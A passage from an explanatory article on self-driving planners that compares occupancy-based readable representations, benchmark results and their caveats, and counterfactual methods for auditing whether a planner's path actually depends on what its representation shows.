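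| P3 | Predicted occupancy | 0.17% | 1.78% | 3.34 m |

P3 had the fewest collisions and stayed slightly closer to the human path than the network trained only to imitate it. The two planners that use a readable layer for all other road users had the lowest collision rates.

The gap between P3 and the Neural Motion Planner doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because P3 also checks the whole area under the car instead of one central cell, generates better candidate paths and uses the intended route. Sadat and colleagues suggest that the consistent use of perception and prediction could explain the gap, and they mention the larger area checked as another possible cause.

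Their ablation is more informative because its five versions differ in fewer ways.

| What the planner receives | Training | Collisions up to 3 s | Collisions up to 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast paths of detected objects | Separate | 0.40% | 2.94% |
| Forecast paths of detected objects | Joint | 0.32% | 2.21% |
| The same kind of forecast paths, drawn onto an occupancy grid | Separate | 0.22% | 2.36% |
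| Occupancy predicted directly | Separate | 0.20% | 1.96% |
| Occupancy predicted directly | Joint | 0.17% | 1.78% |

From the first row to the last, the five-second collision rate falls by 1.16 percentage points. Half of that, 0.58 points, comes from drawing the forecast paths onto a grid. The detector has already dropped its low-confidence objects before this step, so the gain can't come from keeping them. It probably comes from the way the planner calculates costs on a grid. Predicting occupancy directly removes another 0.40 points. Avoiding a confidence threshold could account for at most that much, because this step also changes how the system forecasts movement. Joint training removes the last 0.18 points, compared with 0.73 points for the planner that used forecast paths.

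All five versions in the ablation use a readable layer, so it can't show whether P3 would drive better or worse without one. The tables also give a single figure per version, with no indication of how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

### Hidden cars at a junction

In simulation, Sadat and colleagues also tested P3 and the jointly trained planner that uses forecast paths. In every scene, the car approaches a junction where one or two other vehicles, hidden at first, break the traffic rules and cross its route. They made 80 scenes by changing the other vehicles' starting speeds and positions.

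P3 collided in 9.8 per cent of runs and the other planner in 18.5 per cent. P3 also drove more smoothly and more slowly, averaging 8.6 metres per second against 9.1. These results fit the idea that a map of uncertain and hidden road users makes the car approach a blind junction more carefully.

This evidence is narrow because all 80 scenes are variations on one situation. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of collisions in 80 runs, so the rates must come from a different number of runs, which the paper doesn't give. With 80 runs, they would mean roughly 8 collisions against 15, few enough that chance could plausibly explain the difference. The other vehicles never react to the car, whereas a real driver might brake. Both planners depend on a readable layer, so the test doesn't compare them with a direct policy.

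Outsiders could not easily check the results either, because the recordings were private and the researchers supplied their own simulation. *ST-P3*, a 2022 paper on a camera-based planner, notes that the groups working on lidar planners of this kind had not released their data or the systems they compared against.

### What the occupancy maps leave out

After a collision, an auditor could break down the cost of each of P3's candidate paths by class and by moment. In the worked example, the auditor would find that the car slowed because slowing had a cost of 2.8, while driving on had a cost of 4, with 2 for possible overlap with the pedestrian and 2 for speed. The 2019 planner's cost volume can't be broken down this way because it gives one number per cell without separating the reasons for it.

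The breakdown stops at the occupancy map, so it doesn't show why the network gave that cell a 10 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian. That number comes from unlabelled features, like those in a direct policy. A few laser points might have reflected off somebody's leg, or the network might have learned that people often stand near crossings. It could learn this because it also uses the stored map, which Sadat and colleagues include partly because it strongly indicates where road users are likely to be.

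The map can also be useful for driving even when it shows the scene incorrectly. In another example scene, the predicted occupancy of a garbage truck also covers a person standing beside it. The car leaves room for both, but someone reading only the truck's layer would not know that a person was there.

Each probability is marginal, meaning it describes one cell at one moment without regard to the others. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap from opposite sides and exactly one will go first. The map shows a 50 per cent chance that each car is in the gap, and it would show the same if both might enter together. It doesn't record which patch belongs to which car or how one driver's decision affects the other's.

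P3 also predicts one set of occupancy maps before it compares candidate paths. A driver in the next lane might make room if the car signalled and began to merge, but P3 judges the merging path against the same predicted occupancy as the path that stays in lane. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021), written by three researchers who also worked on P3, points out that the maps contain no speeds. The planner therefore can't work out a safe following distance, which depends on the speed of the vehicle in front. P3's supplementary material defines a following-distance cost only for the versions that use boxes.

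### MP3 and the moving grid

MP3 replaces the eleven separate predictions with one map of present occupancy and a forecast of how each occupied patch will move. Each patch can have several possible movements, such as going straight on or turning right, each with its own probability. The system then carries the occupancy forward one step at a time:

$$p(O_{t+1,i}) = 1 - \prod_{j} \left(1 - p(F_{j \to i})\right)$$

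Here $p(F_{j \to i})$ is the probability that something occupies cell $j$ now and moves to cell $i$ in the next step. If this probability is 0.3 for one cell and 0.2 for another, the predicted occupancy probability of cell $i$ is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The calculation treats the two movements as independent, even if both cells are part of the same van.

An auditor can now trace a patch of future occupancy back to where it started, and the planner can use speeds to calculate a following distance. MP3 also works without a detailed stored map. It uses lidar to predict the drivable area, the lanes the car may use and the junctions, and gives these to the planner as further readable layers. The bottleneck therefore also includes the road layout, although a separate camera system still has to read the traffic lights.

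Casas and colleagues abandoned joint training because they found it more stable to train the readable layers first, freeze them, and then train the planner's cost weights. Freezing the layers also prevents planning errors from distorting the maps.

The researchers tested MP3 in 164 difficult simulated scenes, in which other vehicles followed their recorded movements until the car's driving departed from the recording, then began to react. A run succeeded only if the car stayed on the road and on its route, kept out of oncoming traffic and hit nothing. MP3 succeeded in 74 per cent of runs. The Neural Motion Planner, which the researchers had adapted to follow turning instructions, succeeded in 21 per cent, and direct imitation succeeded in none.

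Direct imitation had looked much better in the open-loop test on recordings, where 2.2 per cent of its paths led to a collision within three seconds. Casas and colleagues treat their open-loop results as secondary because small errors can't build up in such a test.

### QuAD and occupancy on request

Most of the 770,000 cells in each P3 layer are far from any path the car could take. Agro and colleagues therefore built a network that gives the probability of occupancy at any requested point and time, without computing a full grid. *QuAD*, from 2024, uses this network in a planner for motorway driving. The planner generates candidate paths first, then queries the network only at points under and around the car's position along each path.

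Many candidates overlap, so QuAD rounds the requested points to a half-metre grid and removes duplicates. This cuts the number of requests from millions to tens of thousands and the computing time from about 700 to 250 milliseconds, but the collision rate rises from about 1 to 2 per cent.

The predicted occupancy still determines the safety cost, but a log of the planner's requests would cover only ground near the candidate paths. To see the occupancy elsewhere, an auditor would have to rerun the frozen network on the recorded lidar data.

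QuAD's tests are more useful than P3's original simulation for judging the bottleneck, because they run direct policies and occupancy planners in the same closed-loop scenes. The tests use about 200 scenes with events such as vehicles cutting in and blocked lanes.

| Planner | Source of the safety information | Runs with a collision | Reached the goal without a collision or violation |
|---|---|---|---|
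| QuAD | Occupancy at requested points | 2.1% | 84.7% |
| P3 | Occupancy grid | 6.8% | 76.3% |
| Neural Motion Planner | Learned costs | 14.2% | 51.6% |
| Direct imitation | Unlabelled features | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| OccFlow | Occupancy grid, different network | 30.5% | 60.5% |

P3 again did better than the Neural Motion Planner, this time in a two-stage version trained like MP3. But OccFlow, which uses an occupancy grid in the same way, had the most collisions of the five and collided more than four times as often as P3. A planner that has to use its occupancy predictions depends heavily on how good they are. Direct imitation had fewer collisions than OccFlow partly because it covered an average of only 65 metres before leaving the road, compared with 385 metres for OccFlow.

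All these planners, from the Neural Motion Planner to QuAD, come from overlapping teams around Raquel Urtasun, first at Uber and then at the self-driving company Waabi, and each team tested its own system. Hu and colleagues, working mainly in Shanghai, built a camera-based version with public code and tested it on a public dataset and in CARLA, an open simulator. They kept the predicted occupancy but added a learned cost volume and a final step that adjusts the chosen path using features from the front camera. This step lets the car respond to traffic lights, but it also lets unlabelled information about a cyclist affect the path without passing through the occupancy map.

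More recent systems generate future occupancy and the car's own path with the same model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces this approach to a system called OccWorld and notes that it depends on expensive three-dimensional labels. *OccWAM* (2026) produces occupancy and path together, then uses the first version of the path to refine both. Both outputs draw on the same scene features, so the occupancy can still influence the path, but information about other road users no longer has to pass through the occupancy to reach the path.

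## Does a planner need a readable representation to drive well?

Several well-known planners after P3 have dropped its requirement that information about other road users pass through occupancy maps. They still learn to produce maps, boxes or occupancy, but they also use unlabelled features to plan the path. The need for a readable layer is disputed. Such a layer may reduce the number of examples needed to train and check a car, but it requires labels and computing time and discards information the planner could have used.

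### The argument from sample size

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make a mathematical argument for readable parts in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They compare a direct policy with semantic abstraction, which splits the system into parts that have clear meanings, such as a vehicle detector and a lane detector.

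Suppose a direct policy is allowed to fail on at most one example in ten million. Engineers have to test the finished policy on roughly ten million examples to tell whether it meets that limit. With far fewer, a policy that fails twice as often would probably show no failures either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more examples than this test.

In the split system, an accident can require two things to go wrong at once. The car hits another vehicle only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event $z_2$) and the detector misses a vehicle (event $z_1$). The probability of this failure, $g$, is:

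$$P[g] = P[z_2]\,P[z_1 \mid z_2] \le c\,P[z_2]\,P[z_1]$$

The constant $c$ limits how much more likely a miss becomes when a vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think about 1 is a reasonable value for $c$, because dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easy to detect, and an unusual vehicle is more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead.

Because the probabilities multiply, moderate evidence about each part can establish a very low accident rate. If three such events each have a probability of one in a million and $c$ is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low for any fleet to confirm by driving. By their formula, about 18 million examples without an occurrence are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that an event's probability is below one in a million.

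The weak point is $c$. Suppose a cyclist is in a dangerous position in one moment out of 10,000, and the detector misses a cyclist somewhere in view in one moment out of 1,000. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in ten million moments. But when a cyclist rides out from behind a van, the van that hid them creates the danger and also makes a miss more likely. If the detector misses one in ten cyclists in dangerous positions, the true rate is one in 100,000, which is 100 times the independent rate, so $c$ is 100.

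Engineers could measure $c$, but that would take as much data as testing the whole system. To check that the detector misses no more than one dangerous cyclist in 1,000, they need to record at least 1,000 dangerous cyclists. If one appears in every 10,000 moments, they would have to record ten million moments. They could stage the dangerous scenes on a test track instead, but then they would have to show that the staged scenes resemble real ones.

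The calculation also assumes that the car responds to whatever the detector finds. If a planner outputs boxes but doesn't use them to drive, the detector's miss rate doesn't limit the planner's accident rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua include a separate term for failures that happen even when every part has worked, such as a burst tyre, and assume that it is close to zero. A ladder in the lane that no part of the system covers would also fall under this term.

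Later theory gives some support to training on intermediate steps, though it isn't about driving. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers systems that apply one learned rule repeatedly to reach an answer. It shows that the number of training examples required doesn't grow with the number of steps if the data include every step, but can grow in proportion to it if they include only the final answer. However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the steps are hard to learn but the final answer requires no examples, because it is the same whichever rule is correct. Driving has milder versions of this, such as when a car stops behind a large stationary object without working out whether it is a van or a skip.

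### UniAD and the corrected path

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, which detects and tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts movement, predicts occupancy and plans, all from camera images. Guan and colleagues call UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organizes the other tasks around the final plan.

Its modules exchange queries, which are lists of learned numbers. Each query stands for one road user or one piece of the map, but the individual numbers have no stated meaning. The planner starts from a query for the car itself, which has already exchanged information with the other queries. It combines this query with a command such as "turn left", uses the unlabelled bird's-eye-view features of the whole scene, and produces a first path, $\hat{\tau}$.

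When the car is driving, a second step adjusts that path using the predicted occupancy:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau} \left[\, \lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_{t} D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^{t}) \right]$$

The first term keeps the final path $\tau^{*}$ close to the first path. The second adds a penalty $D$ for every nearby cell that the occupancy map $\hat{O}^{t}$ marks as occupied at moment $t$, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer to the cell. The two $\lambda$ weights set the balance between these terms. If the first path clips the van's corner, this step moves the path away from the van.

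The occupancy map is therefore a partial input. It can move the path, but information about the cyclist can also reach the path through the features. The map in this step is binary, so a cell with a low probability of containing a cyclist counts as empty, as it would with a detector's threshold. If engineers switched the occupancy module off, the car would drive the first path, and an auditor could no longer compare $\hat{\tau}$ with $\tau^{*}$ to see exactly how far predicted occupancy moved the car. With or without the module, nothing readable explains why the first path went where it did.

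Hu and colleagues argue that tasks should pass information to one another. When separate heads only share features, training for one task can make another worse, an effect they call negative transfer. They report that their ablations support passing information between tasks, and that their system, UniAD, substantially outperformed earlier systems on all its tasks.

A later experiment suggests that the plan depends only loosely on how good the readable outputs are. In *FlowAD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the part of UniAD that combines information from successive moments. The tracking score fell by 16 per cent, from 0.359 to 0.303, and forecast errors rose by about 20 per cent. But the plan's average distance from the human path rose by only 5 per cent, from 1.03 to 1.08 metres, and the collision rate went from 0.31 to 0.33 per cent. They conclude that the design doesn't account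 for how the car's own movement changes what it observes next. Another explanation is that this open-loop test rarely requires good tracking.

### PARA-Drive and planners with fewer labels

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) built a framework for adding, removing and rewiring the modules of self-driving systems. They found that a planner could match the best published results with only the bird's-eye-view features and a command as input. In the resulting system, the mapping, forecasting and occupancy modules run in parallel with the planner. They state that no module depends on another, and that engineers can turn modules off to make the system faster.

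Weng and colleagues report that their parallel design reduces the distance between the planned path and the human path by up to 28.8 per cent and collisions by up to 43.3 per cent compared with earlier systems, while running nearly three times as fast. The readable tasks still matter in training, and they describe forecasts for individual road users, scene-wide occupancy and mapping as crucial to the design's performance. Without the mapping task, the planned path could leave the lane or the road even when its distance and collision scores hardly changed.

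The readable modules are a side output, so switching them off doesn't change the path, but the log then contains nothing an auditor can read. Weng and colleagues say the extra speed doesn't compromise interpretability, which is true only while the modules are running. After a collision, an investigator with the stored camera images could run the modules to check whether the shared features contained the cyclist. This would not show whether the planner used that information.

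*DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that the PARA-Drive experiments couldn't measure real planning ability because they were all open-loop. There is some closed-loop evidence for UAD, another planner with fewer readable parts, presented in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024). UAD uses neither the usual chain of perception modules nor three-dimensional labels drawn by people. On long routes in the CARLA simulator, it beat VAD, a planner that represents the scene as vectors, by 41 points on a driving score. Its open-loop collision rate at three seconds was also lower than UniAD's, at 0.43 per cent against 0.71.

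### A planner with no view of the road

Most of the open-loop results come from nuScenes, a public collection of short recorded drives. In most of these drives the car goes straight ahead, and its speed and direction are enough to predict its path over the next three seconds quite well. AD-MLP is a small network that plans from the car's own motion, with no perception. Weng and colleagues scored it on the whole validation set, then on 686 moments when the car was turning or changing lanes.

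| Planner | Collisions, all scenes | Distance to human path, all scenes | Collisions, turns and lane changes | Distance to human path, turns and lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 0.20% | 0.56 m | 0.94% | 0.94 m |
| VAD | 0.30% | 0.78 m | 0.34% | 1.08 m |
| UniAD | 0.40% | 0.83 m | 0.15% | 0.99 m |

On the full set, the planner with no view of the road scored best on both collisions and closeness to the human path. On turns and lane changes, it still stayed closest to the human path but collided about six times as often as UniAD. If removing a readable module leaves the full-set scores unchanged, that is therefore very weak evidence that the planner can drive well without it, because those scores may not change even when every camera is removed.

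Research groups also calculated their scores differently. VAD's published figure for three seconds was an average over all the moments up to then. Scored at three seconds only, its collision rate rose from 0.40 to 1.11 per cent. UniAD's scoring left out pedestrians, and including them raised its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.40 per cent. One widely used version of the test did not account for the direction the car was facing and divided the ground into half-metre cells. It counted even the human driver's recorded path as colliding 0.38 per cent of the time.

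VAD had a better published average distance than UniAD, 0.72 metres compared with 1.03. After Weng and colleagues scored both planners by the same rules and removed an artefact at the start of each clip, the distances were 0.91 metres for VAD and 0.95 for UniAD, and UniAD had fewer collisions.

### Results when the plan has consequences

Two newer benchmarks make it harder to score well without perceiving the road. NAVSIM uses real recordings but filters out trivial scenes, such as those where the car is stationary or holds a constant speed. It simulates the car following its plan while other road users move as recorded. The score, out of 100, combines avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on drivable ground, time to collision, comfort and progress. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and tests planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

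*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its planner, VeteranAD, with earlier systems on both. AD-MLP succeeded on none of the Bench2Drive routes.

| Planner | Role of the readable part | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Partial input | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| PARA-Drive | Side output | 84.0 | not listed | not listed |
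| TCP, trajectory version | None | not listed | 59.9 | 30.0% |
| VeteranAD | Partial input | 90.2 | 64.2 | 33.9% |

VeteranAD decodes boxes and a map from its features. Its planner uses unlabelled image, bird's-eye-view and road-user features, but it also uses the decoded positions of road users to calculate how far each one is from the candidate path. Removing any one of the three kinds of features lowered its NAVSIM score by between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

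These results don't clearly favour either side. The two partial-input planners are 6.8 points apart on NAVSIM, while UniAD and PARA-Drive differ by only 0.6, so other design choices matter far more than the role of the readable part. TransFuser, which Weng and colleagues class with planners that work directly from sensor data, also scored 84.0, though it had the help of lidar. TCP, also in that class, completed nearly twice as many Bench2Drive routes as UniAD, but unlike UniAD it was trained partly on the internal features of an expert driving program.

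DriveTransformer had the highest success rate in the comparison, at 35.0 per cent, and succeeded on about three more routes than VeteranAD. Even so, it failed on almost two-thirds of the routes, so none of these systems drives well enough to show that any design is sufficient for a real car.

UniAD, PARA-Drive and VeteranAD all use unlabelled features when planning the path, so their scores don't measure how a full bottleneck would affect driving performance. The closest evidence still comes from the Uber and Waabi teams' own closed-loop tests, in which most of the occupancy planners beat direct imitation.

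### Occupancy that selects or corrects a path

Several designs from 2026 bring predicted occupancy back into planning without making it a bottleneck. ROIDrive, the system in *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds a risk-weighted occupancy map to an existing planner, GenAD. The average collision rate fell from 0.40 to 0.26 per cent under UniAD's scoring rules and from 0.17 to 0.08 per cent under ST-P3's. *UnsDrive* (2026) deals with places with little road structure and uses a map that marks areas whose contents are unknown. Supplying this map to the planner cut open-loop collisions by roughly a third, and training the path to agree with the map cut them by another 46 per cent.

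Both cases compare the same planner with and without occupancy, which makes them better evidence than a comparison between whole systems. They suggest that occupancy helps a planner that already has unlabelled features, at least when tested on recorded driving.

Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RiskWorld*, a different group from the one behind the Neural Motion Planner, use occupancy to decide whether to replace a path. Their system starts with 12 candidates and picks one by looking at the present scene. It then forecasts occupancy for the next three seconds. For each candidate $k$ and moment $t$, it compares the forecast under the car's body with what would be there if nothing had moved, and raises the candidate's collision score by:

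$$b_{k,t} = \beta\,\gamma_{k,t}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert \delta E_{k,t} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\left[\delta\rho_{k,t}\right]_{+}$$

Here $\delta\rho_{k,t}$ is the rise in the highest occupancy under the car, and the brackets set any fall to zero. The other terms depend on unlabelled features, where $\delta E_{k,t}$ is how much those features differ between the two cases, $d$ is their number, and $\gamma_{k,t}$ is a learned strength. The constant $\beta$ scales the result. If the forecast shows no extra occupancy under the car, the correction is zero whatever the features contain.

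Suppose the parked van is about to pull out. The forecast shows occupancy spreading into the lane, so the risk score of the path past the van rises. The system switches to another candidate only if that candidate is no riskier on any measure, is clearly safer on at least one, and isn't expected to stray much further from what a human would do. An auditor with the log could see which patch of forecast occupancy triggered the change, but there is no such explanation for the original choice.

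In the ablation, this step lowered the collision rate over three seconds from 0.17 to 0.14 per cent. With 5,119 test examples and six moments in each, the number of colliding moments fell from roughly 52 to 43, a small difference that comes from a single trained system. The test was open-loop, and RiskWorld received the labelled positions of other road users, so the result is weak evidence of how a car would perform if it had to detect them itself. Zeng and colleagues also state that their constraints don't guarantee collision avoidance.

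*V2X-WAM* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2026) links occupancy to the path less directly. It combines a car's sensors with those of a roadside unit, which might well detect the cyclist behind the van. The system proposes a path, predicts how occupancy will develop if the car follows it, and then corrects the path. The correction uses the unlabelled features from which the system draws the occupancy map, averaged over the entire area, rather than the map itself. Erasing the finished map would leave the path unchanged, so the map is a side output even though the computation behind it affects the plan.

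On recorded drives, V2X-WAM had an average collision rate of 0.01 per cent, against 0.12 per cent for the best earlier system that used roadside data. In ablation tests, removing the whole link between predicted futures and the path raised the rate only to 0.02 per cent. Removing just the step that carries occupied patches forward along their predicted motion when drawing the occupancy map raised it to 0.24 per cent. This larger increase is puzzling because the path never uses the finished map, so it must come from how the change altered training, or from chance. The occupancy maps are also rough, with the overlap between predicted and true occupied cells averaging 23 per cent of their combined area, so an auditor should be careful about treating them as a record of the scene.

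| System | Readable part | Role | Effect of switching it off while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Occupancy | Partial input | The car drives the uncorrected path, and the log no longer shows what the correction avoided |
| PARA-Drive | Map, forecasts, occupancy | Side output | The path stays the same, and the log has nothing readable |
| RiskWorld | Forecast occupancy | Partial input | The car keeps its first choice, and the log no longer shows predicted hazards |
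| V2X-WAM | Finished occupancy maps | Side output | The path stays the same, and the log loses its picture of the predicted scene |

### What the readable layer costs

The most obvious drawback of a readable representation is the labels it needs. The comparison in *RiskWorld* lists UniAD as trained with labels for the map, boxes, movement, tracks and occupancy, and ResWorld, a 2026 planner, as trained on recorded paths alone. ResWorld had the lowest average distance to the human path in that comparison, 0.35 metres, and the lowest average collision rate, 0.07 per cent. These nuScenes open-loop scores are weak evidence about driving, but they show that a planner can reach the top of that benchmark without perception labels.

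Computing time matters because a slow planner reacts late. UniAD produces 1.8 plans per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers more than 5 metres between plans. ResWorld produces 10.3 plans per second. Yet RiskWorld, which forecasts occupancy, produces 11.5, partly because it computes one forecast and uses it for every candidate plan. Raising the number of candidates from 1 to 24 added only about one millisecond. RiskWorld also doesn't have to detect road users, because it is given their positions. UniAD's slowness therefore seems to come more from its particular chain of modules than from readability.

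The loss of information is harder to fix. P3's probabilities avoid some of the loss that a detector's threshold causes, but any readable layer can carry only what its designers chose to represent. A cyclist who glances over their shoulder is probably about to move out, and a van with its front wheels turned may be about to leave the kerb. An occupancy grid can express these cues only as a change in the predicted position of the cyclist or the van, and only if the network has learned the connection. Passing the features directly to the planner preserves the cues, but then the log no longer contains everything about the cyclist that could have influenced the car's driving.

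## How can an auditor tell whether the plan depends on what the representation shows?

An auditor can find out what a plan depended on by changing one thing in the scene, rerunning the planner and measuring how far the path moves. Checking that the representation was correct isn't enough, because a network that learns from recorded drivers can learn to act correctly for the wrong reason.

### Learning to brake from the brake light

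*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the recorded driving closely, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network with the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light now comes on only if the network has already braked.

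This failure is called causal confusion, in which the imitator is wrong about what caused the expert's actions. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose it, because a human drove in those too and the light still comes on with every press of the pedal. The failure can show up only when the network drives. Its own actions then control the light, so the light no longer indicates what a human driver would do.

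de Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so they are weak evidence alone. However, de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. Most planners know the car's own motion, a cue strong enough to let one with no view of the road score well on nuScenes.

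A display can be correct even when the planner doesn't use it. For example, a car might draw a box around a cyclist but brake at the right moment only because it was already slowing down for another reason. Its log would look just like the log of a car that braked for the cyclist.

De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. If somebody switched the brake light on by hand, a human driver would brake no more than before, which shows that the light doesn't cause the braking. An auditor can intervene on a planner's inputs in the same way.

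### The dependence test

1. Save everything the planner received at one moment, including the map, the route and the car's own speed.
2. Remove one object from the representation, or move it, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the planner again, with the same random seed if it samples its paths.
4. Measure how far the path and the planned speed changed.
5. Compare the change with the planner's ordinary variation, and with the change that physics warrants.

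In the street scene, the car approaches the van at 10 metres per second and might plan to brake hard and stop after 10 metres. If the plan without the cyclist covers 30 metres in three seconds, the cyclist accounts for the 20-metre difference. If both plans cover 30 metres, the cyclist appears in the log but had no effect on the plan.

Ordinary variation matters because a planner's output can change for trivial reasons. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects. The order of the list has no meaning, but shuffling it changed the plan. They set thresholds at the 99th percentile of these changes, which was 2.0 metres per second for speed and 1.5 metres for the path. They then scored each object $o$ by removing it:

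$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0},\; \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is above 1. This threshold is high, since an object that slows the car by 1.9 metres per second (nearly 7 kilometres per hour) counts as irrelevant.

A plan can be correct even if it doesn't change when the auditor deletes an object. If two cyclists ride side by side, the car should still brake after the auditor deletes one of them, so the auditor has to delete both. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, which it calls a dormant object. A pedestrian standing beside a crossing doesn't constrain the car yet, but would if they stepped into the road. Deleting that pedestrian may rightly leave the plan unchanged, so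 moving them onto the crossing is a more informative test.

What the auditor has to edit depends on the planner's design.

| Design | What to edit | What it means if the path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The cyclist in the readable layer | The planner isn't responding to what the layer shows of the cyclist |
| Partial input | The cyclist in the readable layer, then in the sensor data | After the first edit alone, the unlabelled features may still carry the cyclist |
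| Side output | The unlabelled features or the sensor data | Editing the display never changes the path, so only the deeper edit is informative |
| Direct policy | The camera images or laser points | The planner isn't responding to the cyclist, or the edit left traces of them |

Even with a bottleneck, the edit may take some judgement. P3's occupancy grid doesn't distinguish individual road users, so to remove a cyclist, the auditor has to decide which patches belong to the cyclist and clear them at every future moment, including any probability in the hidden category.

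*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) gives a simple protocol for camera-based planners. Software edits the front image, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and the planner runs again with the car's past motion and intended route unchanged. The edits come from a short list of permitted types, which makes results easier to compare between scenes.

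### Shortcuts in PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 is well suited to these tests. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) explains that researchers can move, add or delete objects directly, which is much harder with camera images. The planner receives each object as a box with a position, heading and class, along with the road layout, speed limit and route. The list of boxes is therefore a bottleneck for information about objects. The CARLA simulator supplies the true positions, which rules out perception errors as the cause of a bad plan.

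The planner had learned to steer around construction sites in its own lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also swerved when the site was at the right-hand side of the lane. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner didn't react to the sign.

The fault showed up only when the researchers moved the construction site or removed part of it. If they had deleted the whole site, the swerve would have disappeared, as it should, and the auditor would have concluded that the planner responds correctly to construction sites.

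Gerstenecker and colleagues found another fault in PlanT 2.0 by moving the car closer to the obstacle. The planner kept roughly the same shape of lane change and planned a path into the obstacle. They attribute this to training data in which obstacles vary little and the expert program always changes lanes in the same way. PlanT 2.0 still scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive and successfully completed 83.8 per cent of its routes. A high closed-loop score on familiar scenes therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

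PlanT also has attention weights, which seem to offer an alternative to the dependence test. It is a transformer, a type of network that uses these weights to set how much information flows from each object into each part of the output. The original PlanT paper used the object with the most attention to explain the planner's driving. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez checked explanations of this kind against the effects of actually removing objects in more than 80,000 simulated scenes.

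Attention picked out 98.3 per cent of the relevant objects on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but only 48.6 per cent on straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects. In one junction scene, it highlighted the vehicle directly ahead, which was already leaving, but not the one crossing the car's path.

Attention also highlighted many objects that had little effect on the plan. Even at a setting chosen to reduce such false alarms, only about a quarter of the objects it highlighted on straight roads were relevant. The high thresholds for relevance probably lower this figure, because an object with a modest effect counts as a false alarm. The thresholds can't explain the missed objects, since removing those changed the plan a lot.

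### CADET

After an auditor removes something from the representation, someone still has to judge whether the resulting change in the plan was reasonable. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Geely, automates that judgement for already trained planners that store a separate list of learned numbers, called a query, for each detected object.

CADET removes each query $i$ in turn and measures the change in the planned path, $r_i$. It divides this by the largest change for any object to get an influence score between 0 and 1:

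$$\tilde I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

It then calculates how plausible it is that the object could affect the car, using the system's own detections:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i)\cdot \omega_i$$

The term $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The path term $\pi_i$ measures how far the object and its expected movement overlap the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency term $\tau_i$ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and is zero for objects that are moving away or are both static and off the path. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the object's class and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

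The audit score is high when an object has a lot of influence but little physical relevance:

$$\text{score}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The instability $\sigma_i$ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the score. CADET flags any object that scores above 0.5. A protective gate sets the score to zero if relevance is 0.6 or more, so that the audit never flags an object that could plausibly matter.

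When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a post box beside the road with an influence of 0.9, a relevance of 0.05 and an instability of 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.1 = 0.94, so CADET flags it. A vehicle directly ahead with a relevance of 0.8 scores 0, even if it has more influence than anything else in the scene.

With these settings, the gate matters only when instability is high. Without instability, an object with a relevance of 0.6 could score at most 0.4, which is already below the threshold. Guo and colleagues note that a single-frame audit doesn't measure instability, so the gate can't change which objects CADET flags in such an audit.

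#### The constructed benchmark

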